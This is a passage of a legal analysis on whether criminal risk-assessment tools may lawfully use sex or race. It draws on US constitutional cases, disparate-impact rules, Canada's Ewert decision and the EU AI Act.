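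Later cases suggest that the problem goes beyond how closely sex tracks behavior. In *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994), the Court barred lawyers from removing potential jurors because of their sex, and said that some statistical support for a stereotype does not make it lawful. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), it ordered a state military college to admit women and rejected arguments based on what most women would prefer. Starr uses these cases to argue that sentencing courts can't treat a group's tendencies as evidence about an individual.

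Lightbourne adds that the state has an alternative, because a judge could use a tool that leaves out sex and still get a general idea of a person's risk. The judge can also see whether the defendant is a woman, so the software does not need to adjust her score.

That reply understates the problem. A judge who sees that a defendant is a woman still doesn't know whether her score is two points too high or 25. Lightbourne concedes that a tool that ignores sex would be less accurate, and the error falls mainly on women. The Wisconsin court quoted Melissa Hamilton's view that ignoring sex when predicting recidivism "itself is unjust".

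Defenders of sex-aware scores can also argue that the beer case was different. Oklahoma could have set one drinking age and punished the people who drove drunk, without judging anyone by how others behaved. A court that forecasts reoffending can't avoid this, because even a sex-blind score relies on other people's behavior. A risk score also combines sex with a person's age and record, while the beer law used only sex and age.

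The result would probably depend on the tool. In Kentucky, sex added almost nothing to the PSA's prediction of new arrests, so a county there would struggle to justify using it for that purpose. A county with good local data showing a large remaining difference between men and women would have a better case. Ranking women only against women should be the hardest method to defend, because it doesn't correct the difference that is supposed to justify it. Lightbourne also thinks this method is probably unconstitutional and points out that it can make a woman look riskier than a man with the same characteristics, but considers it less offensive than using sex as an input.

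A man who won such a case might gain little. In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), the Supreme Court held unconstitutional a law that made it easier for unmarried American mothers than for unmarried American fathers to pass on citizenship to children born abroad, but it took away the mothers' advantage instead of extending it to fathers. A court could likewise order a county to return to a risk score that ignores sex, which might put women back in jail without freeing any men.

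### What recent rulings on sex change

The most relevant recent decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), which upheld state laws that limit girls' and women's sports teams to people who are biologically female. Two transgender athletes argued that the states should make exceptions for people who had taken puberty blockers or hormones. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and held that states don't need to compare athletes one by one. It judged the rule by how well it addresses the overall problem, not by how well it works in each case.

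This helps a county that wants to use sex in a risk score, because the county wouldn't have to show that every man it jails is more dangerous than every woman it releases, a standard no risk tool could meet.

But the case was about physical differences such as strength and speed, which the U.S. Supreme Court called inherent. Reoffending is behavior, and the states relied on differences in behavior in the beer and jury cases. The Court also reasoned that judges would find it almost impossible to compare individual athletes fairly. Judges at bail and sentencing hearings assess individuals every day, so a lawyer could argue that they have less need for a general rule about men and women.

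A year earlier, in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the Court had upheld Tennessee's ban on puberty blockers and hormones for minors who want to change gender. It found that the law classified patients by age and by the reason for treatment, so intermediate scrutiny did not apply. A county whose software gives men and women different points is unlikely to avoid intermediate scrutiny this way, because the software clearly classifies people by sex.

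The sports decision may matter more for transgender prisoners. The ruling suggests that the government could choose between PATTERN's two scales by biological sex without making individual exceptions, though the resulting scores might not be accurate. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal appeals courts have disagreed about how strictly to review rules based on gender identity.

### Why race faces a harder test

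A score that used race would have to pass strict scrutiny, which means the government must show that using race is necessary for a compelling interest and narrowly tailored to it. Comments on a draft of the Model Penal Code, an influential set of proposals for state criminal law, suggested that including race in a risk tool might be unconstitutional but that including sex probably was not. Lightbourne sees no good reason for the distinction, since courts review both with special care. But courts review the use of race more strictly, and that difference could easily decide a case.

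In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that race may never count against an applicant or operate as a stereotype. Outside higher education, he said, the Court had accepted only two interests as compelling enough to justify using race: remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, and preventing imminent and serious danger in prisons, such as a race riot.

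Neither interest fits a risk score well. If the Bureau of Prisons lowered Black women's scores on PATTERN's general scale, which overstates their risk, it would be correcting an inaccurate forecast, but an inaccurate forecast isn't necessarily illegal discrimination. And the chance that someone will reoffend over three years isn't an imminent danger in a prison. The Bureau couldn't avoid strict scrutiny by showing that the change would help Black women, because the Court applies the same test whether a racial classification helps or harms a minority.

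Narrow tailoring would be a problem too. Hester and colleagues improved PATTERN's calibration by using race to choose the weights and then scoring everyone by the same formula. If that works nearly as well as scoring people by race, a court could conclude that the Bureau doesn't need to score them that way.

Courts haven't settled whether the Constitution allows even that. A formula that treats everyone alike can still face strict scrutiny if officials adopted it to affect a racial group. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to review a ruling that upheld a selective Virginia high school's new admissions policy. The policy didn't use race, but opponents said the school board had designed it to change the school's racial makeup. The refusal left the ruling in place but didn't settle the question for other courts.

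The 2023 ruling did not change the test for sex. Men who challenge a sex-aware score will probably still quote it, because the Court spent much of the opinion arguing that people should be treated as individuals, as it had in the *Manhart* pension case. But *Manhart* rested on an employment statute, so it doesn't control what a court may do at bail or sentencing.

### Rules for particular tools

Lawmakers and agencies have not taken a consistent position on sex.

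The clearest ban is in federal sentencing law, where Congress requires the US Sentencing Commission to keep its guidelines entirely neutral as to sex, race, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status. Under the 2016 guidelines manual, which Lightbourne cites, sex was not relevant to a sentence. Once the same people are in prison, however, the Bureau scores them on PATTERN's separate scales for men and women, which affect how early they can leave. The neutrality rule doesn't prevent this because it governs the sentencing guidelines, not how the Bureau classifies prisoners.

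California's prison agency openly uses sex in its Static Risk Assessment, which combines it with age and criminal record to estimate a person's chance of a new felony arrest within three years.

The state has been less successful with a tool for women convicted of sex offenses. *Lawsuit challenges Female Sex Offender Risk Assessment tool* (Daily Journal, 2025) reports that an advocacy group, the Alliance for Constitutional Sex Offense Laws, sued over it in Sacramento. The group argued that nobody had validated the tool, that it led to needless restrictions and homelessness among low-risk women on parole, and that too few of these women reoffend for anyone to measure their risk accurately. Four months later, the prison agency stopped using the tool on women, according to *Prison system ends use of disputed sex offender risk tool for women* (Daily Journal, 2025). That article instead describes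 the complaint as a claim that the tool was designed for men.

Either way, the dispute was about evidence, not whether the state may treat women differently. A separate tool for women doesn't help them if it is built on too few cases. PATTERN's violence scale has a milder form of this problem.

Wisconsin had access to a version of COMPAS designed for women but chose not to use it at sentencing. Schimel and Remington told the court that the corrections department planned to use it only to help women prepare for release. Women's sentencing reports would still contain scores from the same assessment that men took.

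### Can a woman challenge a sex-blind score?

If a risk tool uses sex, a man it scores can make the government justify that use. When a tool that ignores sex overstates a woman's risk, she has a much weaker legal claim, because the tool gives her the same score as a man with the same record.

The Supreme Court made such claims very difficult in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans priority for civil service jobs, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, kept losing jobs to men with lower exam scores. The Court upheld the policy because lawmakers had not adopted it in order to hurt women, even if they knew it would. By the same reasoning, a county that knew about the Broward research could keep its sex-blind tool and still win an equal protection case.

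Some civil rights laws don't require proof of intent. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be illegal if it harms one group more than another without adequate justification. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, to eliminate this kind of liability as far as possible. The order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws and regulations that impose it. It also directed the Attorney General to begin repealing such rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination by organizations that receive federal money. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own Title VI disparate-impact rules.

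An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue employers for disparate impact, a right Congress wrote into employment law in 1991. But the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact rules, so they depended on federal agencies to enforce them. A Black defendant who believes that a county's risk tool has an unjustified racial impact has therefore lost the main federal route for that complaint.

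Women lose less protection, partly because Title VI covers race, color and national origin but not sex. The Safe Streets Act of 1968 does forbid sex discrimination by police and corrections agencies that receive certain Justice Department grants, and its regulations also cover discriminatory effects. But the department is now supposed to give cases about discriminatory effects low priority.

Disparate impact was also poorly suited to the harm to women in Broward. These cases usually begin with a gap in outcomes, such as a lower hiring rate for women. COMPAS gave women high scores slightly less often than men, so an investigator who compared only those rates would conclude that women did slightly better. The harm appears only when the investigator compares the scores with later arrests. A woman would have to persuade the investigator that women should have received far fewer high scores.

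The order could still affect what counties do, because it lowers the risk of a federal investigation, which is one reason to correct a biased tool. A county that wants to use sex in its scores also can no longer argue convincingly in court that it had to do so to avoid federal liability. The change extends to lending, where the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to end disparate-impact claims under Regulation B, the rule that also stops lenders from using sex to correct women's scores.

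A woman may have a better argument under due process. In Loomis's case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court affirmed that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information and said that tools that ignore sex misclassify both men and women. If a Wisconsin judge relied on a score that ignored sex and was far too high for women, a female defendant could quote that passage. She would have to show that the score was inaccurate and that the judge had relied on it. As Loomis discovered, reliance is hard to prove when the judge can point to other reasons for the sentence. Lightbourne warns that women harmed by same-sex ranking would face the same difficulty.

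### Canada's duty to check

In 2018, Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, won a case of this kind in Canada. He challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their results could affect his security level and his chances of parole. Developers had tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

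In *Ewert v. Canada*, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Ewert by seven votes to two. It relied on a statute that requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. The service had known since 2000 of concerns that its tools were less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but had kept using them without finding out whether the concerns were justified. The Court said that the service must at least research the question, and that depending on the results it might have to stop using the tools.

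Ewert lost his constitutional claims because he had not proved that the tools overstated Indigenous prisoners' risk, and the Court found too little evidence to decide that they discriminated. He won under the statute because it made the prison service, not the prisoner, responsible for checking the tools. This matters because prisoners rarely have the data to test a risk tool themselves.

The ruling's reasoning could also help women, although the case didn't concern sex. The same statute requires the prison service to respect gender and ethnic differences and to respond to the special needs of women and Indigenous people. If research suggested that a tool overstated women's risk, the service would find it hard to justify not investigating. The Court didn't require separate scores for any group, so the service could respond by adjusting the tool, replacing it or no longer using it.

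### The European Union

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on verifiable facts. The Act treats other tools that help police estimate the risk of reoffending as high-risk systems, which are legal but subject to detailed duties. A COMPAS-style score that an official weighed along with other evidence would probably count as high-risk rather than banned, although the boundary is not yet clear. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027.

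One of those duties is to look for bias in the data, which often requires knowing which group each person belongs to. European data protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive information, including racial or ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. As passed in 2024, the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, such as artificial or anonymous records, wouldn't work. They must also limit who can see the data, not share it with other organizations, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

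Sex is not on the list of especially sensitive data. Under the ordinary data protection rules, a developer can therefore check whether a tool overstates women's risk, but needs the special permission to run the same check by ethnicity. That permission covers finding and correcting bias in a system. It doesn't authorize officials to score each new defendant by ethnicity, and the duty to delete the data would make that impractical.

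The law is less clear on whether officials may score people by sex. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids sex discrimination, and the Court of Justice relied on that ban in *Test-Achats* when it stopped insurers from using sex to set prices. But the ruling also depended on a directive whose purpose was equal treatment in insurance, and no similar directive governs bail or sentencing, which remain largely national matters.

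The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court whose rulings bind every EU country, has accepted a much larger difference in the treatment of men and women. In *Khamtokhu and Aksenchik v. Russia* (2017), two men serving life sentences complained that Russian law spared all women from life imprisonment. The court rejected their sex discrimination complaint by ten votes to seven. It cited pregnancy, motherhood and women's need for protection from violence in prison, not their lower risk of reoffending. A government defending a sex-aware risk score could cite the result but would need a different justification.
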